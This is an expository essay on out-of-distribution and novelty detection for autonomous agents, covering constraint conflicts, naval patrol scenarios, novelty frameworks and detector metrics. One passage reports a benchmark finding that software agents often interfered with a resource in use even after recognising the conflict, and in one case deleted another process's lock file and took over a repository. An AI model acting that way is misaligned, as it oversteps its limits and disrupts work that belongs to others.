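# Recognising new conflict situations: out-of-distribution detection for deployed agents

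## Policies, constraints and conflicts between them

An autonomous agent observes its surroundings and chooses actions to reach a goal without a person directing each step. Self-driving cars, unmanned ships and software assistants are examples. Developers train and test an agent under conditions they can foresee, but after deployment it eventually meets conditions they did not foresee. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is a family of methods for recognising these unforeseen conditions. A detector scores the current situation by comparing it with the training data, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

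An agent can meet unfamiliar situations in which its own obligations conflict. Its orders, the law, ordinary norms and its goal may require different things, so that no action satisfies all of them, and its training may not settle which should take priority. An agent that fails to notice the conflict carries on as though the situation were routine. Noticing it in time is partly a statistical problem and partly a matter of reasoning about rules and plans.

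An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses its actions. In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) write the policy as a function π: S → A from states to actions. At each time step, the agent observes the state s and takes the action π(s), and the world moves to a new state. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, training adjusts π to maximise the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Once the agent performs well and safely enough, its developers freeze the policy and deploy it. The agent's training distribution consists of the situations it met during training, in the proportions in which it met them.

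Wray, Jones and Laird (2025) point out in *Requirements for Recognition and Rapid Response to Unfamiliar Events* that a policy can also come from planning, from instruction or from a programmer who writes it down. In every case, developers have a limited budget and can't cover the infinite number of possible situations, so they make assumptions. For example, a team building a self-driving car for North America might train it only to drive on the right. Wray and colleagues call the sum of such assumptions the agent's design scope.

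A constraint is anything that binds the agent's behaviour, such as an order, a law, a norm, an operating procedure or a goal. Wray, Jones and Laird (2023), in *Computational-level Analysis of Constraint Compliance for General Intelligence*, compare driving with Sudoku to show how untidy real constraints are. Sudoku has unambiguous rules, the whole grid is visible, and the puzzle's design guarantees that the rules don't conflict. A driver has to keep three seconds behind the car in front, which takes constant measurement. The instruction to use caution near pedestrians leaves both "caution" and "near" open to interpretation. Driving rules can also conflict. When another car cuts in on a busy road, the driver loses the three-second gap. Braking hard would restore it, but it is probably better to hold speed and let the gap open slowly, knowing that this breaks the rule.

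A constraint conflict is a situation in which no available course of action satisfies every constraint that applies. Let C(s) be the constraints that apply in situation s and A(s) the courses of action open to the agent. A conflict exists when every member of A(s) violates at least one member of C(s). The conflict is novel if the agent's existing policies also contain no adequate resolution. Being cut off in traffic is a conflict, but hardly a novel one for an experienced driver. The policy function π has a value at s whether or not the conflict is novel.

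### Recognition before action

Jones, Wray and Laird (2025), in *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*, outline how an agent might deal with a novel conflict while it is operating:

1. The agent recognises that the conflict is novel.
2. It assesses the type and structure of the conflict.
3. It works out what further information about the situation might matter, including facts that its policy does not use.
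4. It proposes courses of action, evaluates them and selects one. A course of action here is an extended sequence of actions that the agent treats as a single option.
5. It executes its choice and monitors whether the conflict goes away.

The agent may go back and forth between gathering information and weighing candidates if the first candidates turn out poor.

The steps after recognition are slow and require a great deal of knowledge. An agent cannot go through them before every action, so it needs a way to detect the situations that call for them, and its policy does not provide one. As Haider and colleagues stress, ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithms return an output for any input, and in strange conditions they fail silently, issuing one action after another with no sign of uncertainty.

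Jones and colleagues also require detection to come before the agent acts on its existing policy. They cite Haider and colleagues, whose experiments support a slightly weaker claim. Haider's group trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a box and carry it to a target, then altered the task, for instance by making the box slide at a constant speed. In 100 episodes with the moving box, 68 ended in a dangerous drop. The researchers replayed those episodes and froze the arm at earlier and earlier moments. Freezing it could prevent only 27 of the 68 drops, and on average it had to happen about 20 time steps ahead. So an alarm that comes after the policy has begun to act can still help, as long as it comes while the failure can still be prevented.

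For some agents that point is the first action. Wray and colleagues describe settings where a single failure may destroy the agent, and where it cannot recover spent fuel or lost time or count on meeting the same situation twice. The stricter condition is prudent in these settings, because a routine first move may use up an option that a better decision would have kept.

### The kinds of conflict

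Jones and colleagues divide conflicts into three main types, each with subtypes. A patrol ship could run into any of them.

| Type | Cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsatisfiability: infeasibility | Two constraints directly prescribe contradictory behaviour | One order imposes radio silence; another requires an hourly report by radio |
| Unsatisfiability: incommensurability | The constraints appeal to values with no common unit | A budget prices fuel in dollars; a duty of rescue puts no price on a life |
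| Mutual exclusivity: contention for time | The required actions need more time than there is | Two distant ships call for help at once |
| Mutual exclusivity: contention for space | The required actions need more space than there is | Two lifeboats need a deck that holds one |
| Mutual exclusivity: causal preclusion | Satisfying one constraint changes the world so that another becomes impossible | Sinking a burning wreck clears the sea lane and destroys evidence the ship must preserve |
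| Uncertainty: epistemic | The agent lacks knowledge about the world | An unidentified object drifts by during an urgent task |
| Uncertainty: probabilistic | Chance affects the outcome, so the agent cannot determine it beforehand | A search may or may not find a survivor before fuel runs low |

Several types can occur in one situation. Unsatisfiability also covers constraints that look compatible until someone draws out their logical consequences.

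The taxonomy is based on the idea that a conflict arises when the agent does not know enough to make a compliant choice. It may not know enough about the situation, how the constraints apply to it, which actions are available, or what those actions would achieve. This idea fits uncertainty well but mutual exclusivity less well. Perfect knowledge would not let an agent put one ship in two places at once, though it might reveal an option that the agent had overlooked.

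Developers can do much about unsatisfiability in advance. A contradiction between two rules is in the rules themselves, so the people who write them can look for it and rank one rule above the other. Mutual exclusivity and uncertainty depend on circumstances, and Jones and colleagues call such conflicts situational. For example, an order to protect merchant ships causes no conflict until two ships need protection at the same time.

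They think situational conflicts will remain after any amount of preparation because nobody can anticipate every interaction between a set of constraints and an open world. Wray and colleagues had argued in 2023 that nobody can evaluate all combinations of contexts either. Thirty constraints form 435 pairs and more than a billion subsets, and any subset may clash in some circumstances and not in others. Marron, Pollack and colleagues (2020), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, add that new inventions will appear after the design is finished, that people will use a system in places and ways its designers never considered, and that several events the designers overlooked may happen together.

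These arguments make it very plausible that no developer can list every conflict, but they do not show how many unlisted conflicts a well-trained policy would handle by generalising from similar cases. An unforeseen conflict does not count as novel if the policy happens to resolve it well. Jones and colleagues do not estimate how many unlisted conflicts the policy would not resolve well, and the case for a detector depends partly on that number.

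### One ship, four attacks

Jones and colleagues studied what an agent needs to know in a conflict by giving one a role much like a captain's, in command of an unmanned naval ship. They adapted their scenarios from *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020), a US Naval Postgraduate School report that sets out orders for unmanned vehicles in a form both people and machines can read. In the report's counter-piracy mission, the vehicle finds the merchant ship and the pirates' small boats, identifies each as friend, foe, neutral or unknown, and issues warnings. A human commander must authorise lethal force. The vehicle then attacks if provoked, and stays with the merchant. Steps like these serve as the ship's policy, which covers one gang of pirates attacking one merchant.

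In the version by Jones and colleagues, the pirates have adapted to the patrol and attack four merchant ships at once, without warning. An attack lasts up to 30 minutes and succeeds 95% of the time if nobody interferes. The patrol ship stops an attack if it arrives before the pirates have boarded, but securing one merchant ship takes so long that the patrol ship cannot reach another within the 30 minutes. The patrol ship has a standing duty to interdict pirates, so four instances of the same constraint conflict. The usual remedy, ranking constraints by priority, cannot resolve this conflict because all four have the same rank.

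The researchers ran 1,000 simulated instances, varying mainly where the merchants were at the start, and compared three ways of choosing:

- go to the closest attack;
- go to the ship that would fetch the highest ransom;
- go where the expected marginal gain is greatest, which combines the ransom with the chance of arriving in time.

They scored each strategy by how much ransom it avoided compared with doing nothing. Marginal gain scored best, and the three distributions of outcomes differed significantly. This ranking is not very surprising, since marginal gain targets almost exactly the quantity the researchers measured. It is more telling that the agent had to reinterpret a duty as a matter of costs and benefits before it could choose at all.

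In a second version, command announces in a memo that water cannons, previously found only on the largest tankers, are being installed on tankers and container ships of every size, and that a merchant ship with them can defend itself reasonably well. In the simulations, two of the merchant ships could use them. An agent that ignored the memo did worse than it could have, because it sometimes protected ships that didn't need protection and left others exposed. No statistics from training support the new expectation. The memo's source justifies the change, and the same claim in a random social media post would deserve less weight.

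In the sailor-overboard scenario, a ship's duty to rescue a sailor conflicts with urgent orders to return to base. The sailor falls into the sea unnoticed, and when the alert comes, the ship is 20 nautical miles from port and the sailor is between 5 and 15 miles behind it. The ship has enough fuel to backtrack about 10 miles and still get home, so it can generally recover the sailor only about half the time.

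Jones and colleagues compared two approaches, again over 1,000 simulated scenarios. The first weighs rescue against return, and they tested it with various weights and fuel margins. Under the second, the ship heads home when fuel runs low unless it has already spotted the sailor, in which case it completes the rescue. The second approach did nearly as well as a well-tuned weighing policy on both rescues and safe returns. Under some of the weighing policies, however, the ship turned for home with the sailor in sight, which the totals of rescues and returns did not reveal. Turning back then breaks a norm many people hold firmly, that rescue becomes a duty once the rescuer has seen the person in danger. Jones and colleagues took this norm from earlier literature and did not ask people what they would want the ship to do.

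In a further scenario, described without simulation results, pirates attack the ship while an unidentified object drifts nearby. Normally the ship would have to inspect the object. The agent recalls that it can launch an aerial drone, a capability meant for tracking lifeboats, and sends it to mark the object with a beacon while the ship deals with the pirates. By the definition above, the conflict was only apparent, because a course of action that met both demands, or nearly did, was available from the start.

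### The step without a method

In all of these simulations, the agent has already recognised the conflict. The runs compare decision strategies with and without certain information. None includes a detector, so they cannot provide rates of missed conflicts or false alarms.

The same gap appears in the analysis of what an agent must know. Jones and colleagues identify seven types of knowledge and assign them to the steps of their process. For example, they assign knowledge of how conflicts are structured to assessment and monitoring, and knowledge of how reliable information is to the search for relevant facts. They assign no knowledge to recognition, and say only that it is like OOD detection in learning systems and must happen before the agent acts.

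The comparison is loose, because in April 2025, seven months earlier, the same three researchers had treated OOD situations as only one of three ways to fall outside an agent's design scope. Their example of an OOD situation was a car trained at ordinary speeds that must now drive well above 100 miles per hour, so that familiar features take unfamiliar values. In the second case the agent lacks the right features, as with a lane-following camera whose training included no snow. In the third it cannot observe the difference that matters, as with a car that cannot tell lava from rock. As a remedy, Wray and colleagues proposed general signals modelled on human appraisal, such as how novel or urgent a situation is and how much control the agent has over it, but they presented no implementation.

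The pirate example shows why the choice of detector matters. The ship's orders cover each of the four attacks individually, so a detector that examined the contacts one by one might find nothing unusual. A detector that compared the number of simultaneous attacks with past patrols could well raise an alarm. But it could also raise one if the four attacks were slow and close enough together for the ship to stop them all, because the number would be just as unusual even though there was no conflict.

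## What makes a conflict new to an agent

The four simultaneous attacks look new or familiar depending on what the detector compares them with. The main candidates are the agent's training data, its operational design domain, its knowledge and the competence of its policy. Comparisons with each often produce different results.

A situation is new relative to the training data when it differs enough from the examples the agent learned from, and how much is enough is a matter of choice. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a neural network that sorts pictures into categories such as cat and truck. The network classifies 93.7% of the original pictures correctly. As the researchers brighten the pictures in three steps, its accuracy falls to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%, and no step stands out as the point where the pictures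 become unfamiliar.

The operational design domain is the stated range of conditions for which developers designed and tested the system, such as a patrol area, a maximum wave height and a list of expected threats. Its boundary is clearer because people wrote it down. But Guérin and colleagues point out that programmers often set the limits of the familiar domain without considering how well the model performs beyond them.

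The agent's knowledge is the facts, rules and expectations it can consult while operating, including some that its policy does not use. A new message can change this knowledge within a minute, while the training data and policy stay the same.

A policy's competence is the set of situations in which it chooses properly. People who rely on the agent care about this set most, but it is also the hardest to check, because someone has to know the proper choice in each situation.

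Four cases, three of them based on the naval scenarios, show how the comparisons come apart:

- Dust turns the sky orange, and the ship's camera images are unlike any from training. Waves and visibility stay within the stated limits, forecasters had announced the dust, and the ship steers as well as ever.
- Pirates attack four merchants at once. Each attack is of a familiar kind, but the ship has only ever met them singly.
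- Pirates attack two merchants, as they often did in training, and the ship has learned to protect the more valuable one. Command has just announced in a memo that this merchant can now defend itself.
- A rescue conflicts with an order to return. The ship practised this many times, and it learned to turn for home even with the sailor in sight.

| Case | Unlike the training data? | Outside the design domain? | Contrary to what the agent knew? | Beyond the policy's competence? |
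|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange sky | Yes | No | No | No |
| Four attacks | Only in combination | Only if the developers specified a number of attacks | Yes | Yes |
| Memo | No | No | Yes, until the agent takes in the memo | Yes |
| Sailor in sight | No | No | No | Yes |

The memo case also shows that an agent's knowledge can change without its policy changing. Once the ship has stored the memo, nothing in the scene is new to it, but a frozen policy still sends it to the wrong merchant. A detector that compares camera images with training images will raise an alarm only for the orange sky, which is the only case where the ship doesn't need help.

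### A general theory of novelty

In *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (AAAI 2021), Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues tried to bring such comparisons into one scheme. They complained that decades of work on anomalies, OOD data and unknown categories had produced no consistent definition of novelty. Their scheme separates three spaces.

The world space contains the states w that the world can be in. The observation space contains what reaches the agent. A perceptual operator P, which covers the sensors and any processing outside the agent, turns a world state into an observation x = P(w), usually losing detail. The agent space contains the agent's internal states. At each step the agent uses its observation and previous internal state to move to a new internal state and choose an action. Some internal states may be reserved to indicate that the agent has judged the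 world to be novel.

Novelty then depends on two further ingredients, a record of experience and a measure of dissimilarity. The record E contains every world state the agent has been through, whether or not the agent remembers it. The dissimilarity D between two states is a number, zero or greater, and the task determines how to calculate it. A state w′ is a world novelty if even its nearest neighbour in the record is too far away:

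min D_world(w, w′) > δ_world, taken over all w in E.

Observation novelty is defined the same way, using a dissimilarity D_obs between states as the agent perceives them and a threshold δ_obs. Agent novelty occurs when the agent enters a state reserved for novelty or cannot match the observation to any of its states. Only an oracle, an imagined observer with full access to the world and the record, can establish world novelty for certain.

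Many novelties are harmless, so Boult and colleagues add a measure of harm that they call regret. If ℓ(x, a) is the loss from taking action a after observing x, and a* is the best action given the same observation, then

R(x, a) = ℓ(x, a) − ℓ(x, a*).

The researchers tested the scheme on CartPole, a standard task in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The world state includes gravity, the length of the pole, the strength of the push and any sideways force on the cart. The agent observes only the position and speed of the cart and the angle and angular speed of the pole. They measured the dissimilarity between two worlds as the average squared error that an agent suited to one would make in predicting the next observation in the other. Ordinary geometric distance would have depended on the units of measurement and treated a different starting position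 as a different world.

The size of a prediction error is a poor guide to its importance, even in a task as simple as balancing a pole. When the researchers changed the strength of the push, prediction errors grew with the size of the change, yet the agent balanced the pole as well as before except at extreme values. It also coped with altered gravity and pole length. But when they applied a sideways force, the agent did worse the further that force departed from what it assumed. Boult and colleagues explain that a sideways force changes which push is right. An error about gravity presumably distorts the forecasts for both pushes but still ranks the better one first.

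By combining the three spaces with regret, Boult and colleagues obtain a vocabulary for ways in which novelty and detection can diverge:

- An imperceptible novelty changes the world without changing what the agent can observe. The car that cannot tell lava from rock faces one.
- A faux novelty exists only in the observation or in the agent's verdict, as when a transmission fault garbles the picture of an unchanged scene.
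- An ignored novelty is present in the world or the observation, but the agent does not register it. This may do no harm.
- A managed novelty is a real change that causes almost no regret, like the orange sky.
- A nuisance novelty is one on which regret in the world and regret in the observation space clearly disagree.

Nuisance novelties are mainly a problem for whoever evaluates a detector. *Weibull-Open-World (WOW) Multi-Type Novelty Detection in CartPole3D* (Boult, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a cart that changes colour when the agent receives only positions and speeds. If the evaluators count a missed novelty as a loss, the agent loses points for something it could not see and that did not affect the task. The original theory had ignored random variation, so Boult and colleagues proposed a statistical test. They call a novelty a nuisance if the agent's performance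 stays within two standard deviations of a baseline agent's normal performance while the evaluators' measure moves by more than two standard deviations.

They also stress that familiar things can interact in unfamiliar ways, and they use separate dissimilarity measures for agents, motions, relations and interactions. In their three-dimensional CartPole, balls move around the arena, and one possible novelty is that they begin to coordinate. Detecting pirate gangs that mass their attacks would likewise require a dissimilarity measure for interactions.

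The original theory does not determine which measure to use. Boult and colleagues acknowledge that any task has infinitely many theories of novelty, one for each choice of spaces, measures and thresholds, and warn that a new state may affect a task in ways nobody predicted. Developers who use the scheme must state their choices, which is useful, but a developer who has never thought of coordinated attacks will probably not choose a measure that reveals them.

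Regret measures only the loss an agent could have avoided, so it needs careful interpretation when constraints conflict. In CartPole, a sideways force stronger than the agent's own push topples the pole whatever the agent does. An agent that acts as well as possible there has no regret, although it fails. A constraint conflict is similar because every option violates some constraint and so carries some loss.

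How much was avoidable depends on the standard of comparison. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2020), a longer version of the theory, compares the agent in CartPole with one that takes the best action in the actual world. The 2021 version compares it with one that takes the best action given the same observation. Suppose the patrol ship abandons its search half a mile short of a sailor it has no means of detecting. Judged against the actual world, this was a bad choice, though it may have been a good one given what the ship could observe. The second standard is fairer for judging a policy, since no policy can respond to what the agent cannot observe.

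### New to whom?

In *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*, Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues treat novelty as a relation between some aspect of the environment and a particular agent's mind. They reject the idea, which they find in some earlier work by Boult, that novelty is a property of objects. For example, a mass spectrometer may be new to a diabetes patient but routine for the doctor who uses it to analyse the patient's metabolites.

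They make the relation precise with logic. An agent has a store of knowledge K, made up of explicit facts and rules together with what its neural networks have learned, and it has procedures for drawing inferences from K. An aspect of the environment ν is novel for the agent if the agent cannot derive ν from K, written K ⊬ ν. They then sort novelties by their effect on the agent's plans:

- A prohibitive novelty is one that the agent must learn about before it can find any plan that works. Their introduction offers an example: a bridge has closed, and a self-driving car that has no concept of a car ferry cannot work out how to cross the river.
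- An obstructive novelty makes one of the agent's actions fail. It matters only if the plan relies on that action.
- A beneficial novelty allows a shorter or cheaper plan.
- A nuisance novelty offers no better plan than the agent already had. This is a different meaning from the one Boult and colleagues give the word.

The 2021 theory by Boult and colleagues also defines novelty for a given agent with a given history, so the two accounts disagree less than they seem to. They differ on whether novelty depends on what the agent has experienced or on what it can infer. If an agent has never met a situation but can infer everything about it, the situation may be novel by the record of experience but is not novel by the logical test. If the agent met a situation long ago and kept no trace of it, the results are reversed.

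The logical test also has a drawback. Hardly any agent can derive the exact position of every boat it will see tomorrow, so almost every new scene contains something novel. Goel and colleagues note that each new arrangement of trees in their Minecraft-like test world could count as a novelty, and their agent deals with novelties only when the task requires it. In practice, then, the agent filters novelties mostly by their effect on its plans, much as Boult and colleagues filter them by regret.

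Their relational view fits constraint conflicts well, and it applies to the conflict itself as well as to its novelty. Whether an agent can satisfy every constraint depends on the actions open to it. The patrol ship could deal with both the drifting object and the pirates because it had a drone, but a ship without one may face a real conflict in the same scene.

A ship that has a drone but overlooks it is in a third position, since it believes it faces a conflict when it does not. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (2025) adopts a model of conflict that covers this case by representing the true state of the world separately from the agent's beliefs about it. Conversely, a car that has not seen a cyclist may face a conflict between keeping its lane and keeping its distance without knowing it. A detector that works only from the agent's beliefs will miss the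 car's conflict and may raise a false alarm about the drifting object.

### Unfamiliar data or failing models

Guérin and colleagues object to unfamiliarity as a target altogether. They argue that the purpose of a detector in a safety-critical system is to catch the model's errors, and that researchers took up OOD detection as a substitute for that purpose. Let f(x) be the model's answer to input x, and let Ω(x) be the correct answer. The scope of the model is the set of inputs it gets right:

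D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}.

A perfect error detector raises an alarm exactly when x lies outside D_f. Guérin and colleagues call this out-of-model-scope detection. A perfect OOD detector raises an alarm when x comes from a different distribution than the training data, whether or not the model handles it correctly. Used to detect errors, it therefore gives a false alarm when the model handles an unfamiliar input correctly and misses an error when the model gets a familiar input wrong.

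To see how much this matters, Guérin's group tested two network designs on three collections of familiar images, each paired with nine sets of unfamiliar ones, which gave 54 combinations. Some of the unfamiliar sets contained categories the networks had never learned. Others contained images that were blurred, brightened or pixelated, or that an attacker had altered to fool the network. Because the researchers knew which images were unfamiliar, they could simulate an OOD detector that never made a mistake.

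The flawless detector did best on unknown categories, where the network cannot be right. Even there, it missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most of the experiments, because those errors were on familiar images. With the altered images, it missed a larger share and also rejected many correct answers. The ranking of six real detectors depended on whether the researchers scored them on detecting unfamiliar images or on detecting errors.

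The exact percentages depend on the mix of images in the test, since a set with more familiar images contains more errors that an OOD detector ignores. But better OOD detection would not remove the problem, because the simulated detector was already perfect. The ship that turns for home with the sailor in sight has a form of the same problem. Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, also start from the deployed model rather than from a particular cause of unfamiliarity.

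The obvious reply is that nobody can supply examples of the failures in advance. Guérin and colleagues face the same limitation, because their detectors learn what is normal from the training data and see no examples of unsafe inputs. The most they could do was remove the training images that the network had misclassified, which for one network meant 127 out of 50,000. They tested this remedy on only one detector, and the average share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77%. Boult and colleagues make the more general point that the risk of an unknown state becomes known only afterwards, so regret is a score that someone assigns in hindsight.

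Examples of past conflicts may not help an agent much in recognising new ones either. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with an extra category for "something else" that used cups and skyscrapers as examples. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra category, but it did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Li and colleagues conclude that an extra category works only if its examples represent what the system will meet. They call this unrealistic in many settings, such as autonomous driving, where the unfamiliar cases differ every time.

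Li and colleagues also criticise existing detectors, but for nearly the opposite reason to Guérin's. They argue that common detectors do not measure unfamiliarity. Some measure how uncertain a classifier is about its answer, and others measure how far an input is from the training data, using the features the classifier has learned. A network trained only to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart does not need to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. When Li's group showed images of dogs to such a network, a detector based on feature distance scored 0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

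They also found that classifiers are unusually uncertain about familiar pictures that contain several objects, and they count the resulting alarms as mistakes. For Guérin's purpose some of those alarms might be useful, since the classifier could easily get a picture with several plausible labels wrong. Because the same alarm can count as an error or a success depending on the target, a detector's score means little until its developers say which target they had in mind.

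Guérin and colleagues make the stronger argument about how to judge a detector. An alarm is valuable because it prevents a bad action, and unfamiliarity matters only so far as it predicts one. The reply is persuasive about how to build a detector, because unfamiliarity is one of the few signals available when developers have no examples of failure, and they can use it without treating it as the goal. Guérin and colleagues' argument allows this, since they describe the two settings as ways of evaluating detectors and expect most existing methods to carry over unchanged.

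Constraint conflicts also make evaluation harder. Guérin's group could count errors because people had labelled the pictures, which supplied the function Ω. Nobody has comparable labels for conflicts between duties. Simulated outcomes, such as the ransom avoided in the pirate scenario, are a partial substitute, but totals can hide bad choices, as they did in the sailor scenario.

### A working definition

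Jones and colleagues describe novel conflicts as those "not anticipated pre-deployment". Developers can check this against their own plans, but it doesn't account for what the agent will do. They may foresee a conflict and still train the agent badly for it. The two-part definition given earlier is more useful for detection because it depends on the agent's policy. It requires a constraint conflict that the existing policy does not resolve adequately.

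A policy resolves a conflict "adequately" if no other available course of action would have been clearly better, given what the agent could observe. This regret standard is more workable than requiring the policy to satisfy every constraint, which the first condition rules out. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) notes that almost any set of norms will conflict in some unusual case, and that some philosophers believe in dilemmas with no full resolution. "Better" has to include norms such as the duty to a sailor in sight. Where the constraints have no common unit, people may have to settle for ruling out the choices they would plainly condemn.

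An adequate resolution can depend on someone other than the agent. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* distinguishes resolving a conflict from delegating it to an outside authority, such as a human driver. If an agent reliably hands a certain conflict to a person who has time to decide, that conflict is not new in the sense used here, even though the agent could not have resolved it alone.

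The two conditions need separate tests, because an agent can recognise a conflict and still act badly. *ClashBench* (2026) reports on software agents whose tasks require a resource that something else is already using. The agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7% of runs under default conditions, yet they often interfered anyway. In one case, a lock file showed that another process was changing a code repository, and the agent deleted the lock and took over.

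By this definition, the orange sky is not a novel conflict, because the ship can still satisfy all its constraints. The four attacks are a novel conflict. So are the two attacks after the memo, because the ship still has a duty to both merchants and its learned choice between them is out of date. The sailor case is also a novel conflict, although the ship has met it many times and no comparison with its training data would reveal anything unusual.

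## Statistical tests on a single input

Most OOD detectors judge each input by itself, without regard to what came before. The input may be a camera image, a sentence or a list of measurements that describes the agent's surroundings. In each case the test runs as follows:

1. A neural network turns the input x into features f(x), a list of numbers that usually comes from the layer just before the output. If the input is already a short list of meaningful measurements, developers can skip this step.
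2. The detector computes a score u(x), which should be higher the less familiar the input is.
3. The detector compares the score with a threshold t and raises an alarm if u(x) > t.

Developers set t before deployment by scoring familiar inputs that they kept out of training. If 99% of these score below t, about 1% of the familiar inputs the agent meets later will raise an alarm, as long as conditions stay the same. The best percentage depends on how harmful false alarms and missed novelties are. None of the steps requires an example of an unfamiliar input.

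### Four kinds of score

The simplest score uses a classifier's confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed it as a starting point for better methods, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". A classifier computes a number z_k for each category k and converts these numbers into probabilities with the softmax function:

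p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

The score is u(x) = 1 − max p_k. Developers can apply the same formula to a policy that assigns probabilities to a fixed list of actions.

These probabilities are misleading if taken at face value. The exponential function grows so fast that a lead of 5 over one other class gives a probability of 99.3%. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network that recognises handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. Confidence still separated noise from digits fairly well, because it was even higher for real digits.

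Another score measures distance in feature space. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector μ_c of each category c from the training data. They also compute a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary around those means and how they vary together. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest mean:

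u(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

With one category and one feature, this is the square of the number of standard deviations from the mean. With several features, Σ⁻¹ also takes their correlations into account. Developers need the training data to calculate μ_c and Σ. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* that this is hardly practical for large language models.

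A generative model offers a more direct approach, because it learns how the inputs themselves are distributed. Developers adjust its parameters θ to maximise the sum of log p_θ(x) over the training examples, and then use

u(x) = −log p_θ(x).

The reasoning is that where the density p_θ(x) is low, the agent's other networks have seen too few examples to be reliable.

The last kind of score needs an ensemble, which is a group of M networks that developers train separately for the same task. Let p_m be the probabilities from network m, and p̄ their average over the ensemble. The entropy H(p) = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k measures how uncertain a set of probabilities is, and the disagreement within the ensemble is

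u(x) = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m).

Suppose two networks classify a boat as belonging to fishermen or pirates. If the picture is ambiguous and both networks assign 50% to each answer, their disagreement is 0. If one assigns 99% to fishermen and the other 99% to pirates, the average is still 50% each, but the disagreement is 0.92 bits. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) describes a test in which networks trained on handwritten digits classified letters. Disagreement was higher for letters that looked less like digits, and lowest for I, which looks like a 1.

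### Measuring a detector

Researchers usually test a detector on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The commonest measure is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It equals the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(u(x_new) > u(x_old)) + ½ P(u(x_new) = u(x_old)).

Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

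AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a deployed agent has to use one. The false-positive rate at 95%, or FPR95, is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs and flag the other 5%. "Positive" here means "familiar", so a false positive is a missed novelty rather than a false alarm. A score that carried no information would have an FPR95 of 95%.

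A detector can look good on one measure and poor on the other. Lee and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and used pictures of house numbers as the unfamiliar inputs:

| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier confidence | 0.899 | 67.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.939 | 45.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance with two refinements | 0.991 | 3.6% |

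The plain Mahalanobis score ranks 94% of pairs correctly, but at this threshold it misses almost half of the house numbers. The refinements combine scores from several layers of the network and alter each input slightly to make the difference clearer.

Neither measure depends on how rare unfamiliar inputs are, and on most patrols they are much rarer than ordinary ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that AUROC is not ideal when one kind of input is much more common than the other, so they also report a measure based on precision, the share of alarms that are correct.

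### An unusual combination

The Mahalanobis score can find a combination strange even if each of its parts is ordinary. Suppose a patrol ship measures the number of vessels nearby, x₁, and the amount of radio traffic, x₂. Developers standardise both measurements, so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the training data. Busy seas are usually noisy, and the correlation between the two is ρ = 0.9. The squared Mahalanobis distance is then

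D² = (x₁² − 2ρx₁x₂ + x₂²) / (1 − ρ²).

One day the ship finds itself among many vessels with hardly any radio traffic, at the point (2, −2). Each measurement is two standard deviations from its mean. A 99% test on a single feature raises an alarm only beyond 2.58 standard deviations, so neither measurement triggers one. The joint test gives

D² = (4 + 7.2 + 4) / 0.19 = 80.

If the familiar data follow a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution, 99% of them have a D² below 9.21, so a score of 80 is far over the threshold. The point (2, 2), where the sea is just as busy and the radio is correspondingly noisy, has D² = (4 − 7.2 + 4) / 0.19, or about 4.2, so it raises no alarm.

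The gap between the two measurements explains the difference. In training, x₁ − x₂ had a standard deviation of only 0.45, because the measurements rose and fell together. At (2, −2) the gap is 4, or nearly nine standard deviations. A detector that ignored the correlation would give both points a score of 8 and raise no alarm for either. A joint test could detect the four simultaneous pirate attacks in the same way if developers included the number of attacks as a feature.

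The alarm at (2, −2) shows only that busy seas with little radio traffic were rare in training. The ship's receiver may have failed, or command may have imposed radio silence. Imposed silence creates a constraint conflict if the ship also has orders to report hourly by radio; otherwise, there may be no conflict. The formula for D² includes measurements, means and correlations but not orders or courses of action, so the score would still be 80 if command issued or cancelled the reporting order.

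The score also doesn't show whether the policy would fail. The policy may steer by radar and ignore radio traffic, in which case the unusual silence would not affect it. A crowded sea with many calls, (2, 2), is a likely setting for two ships to ask for help at once, but it passes as normal.

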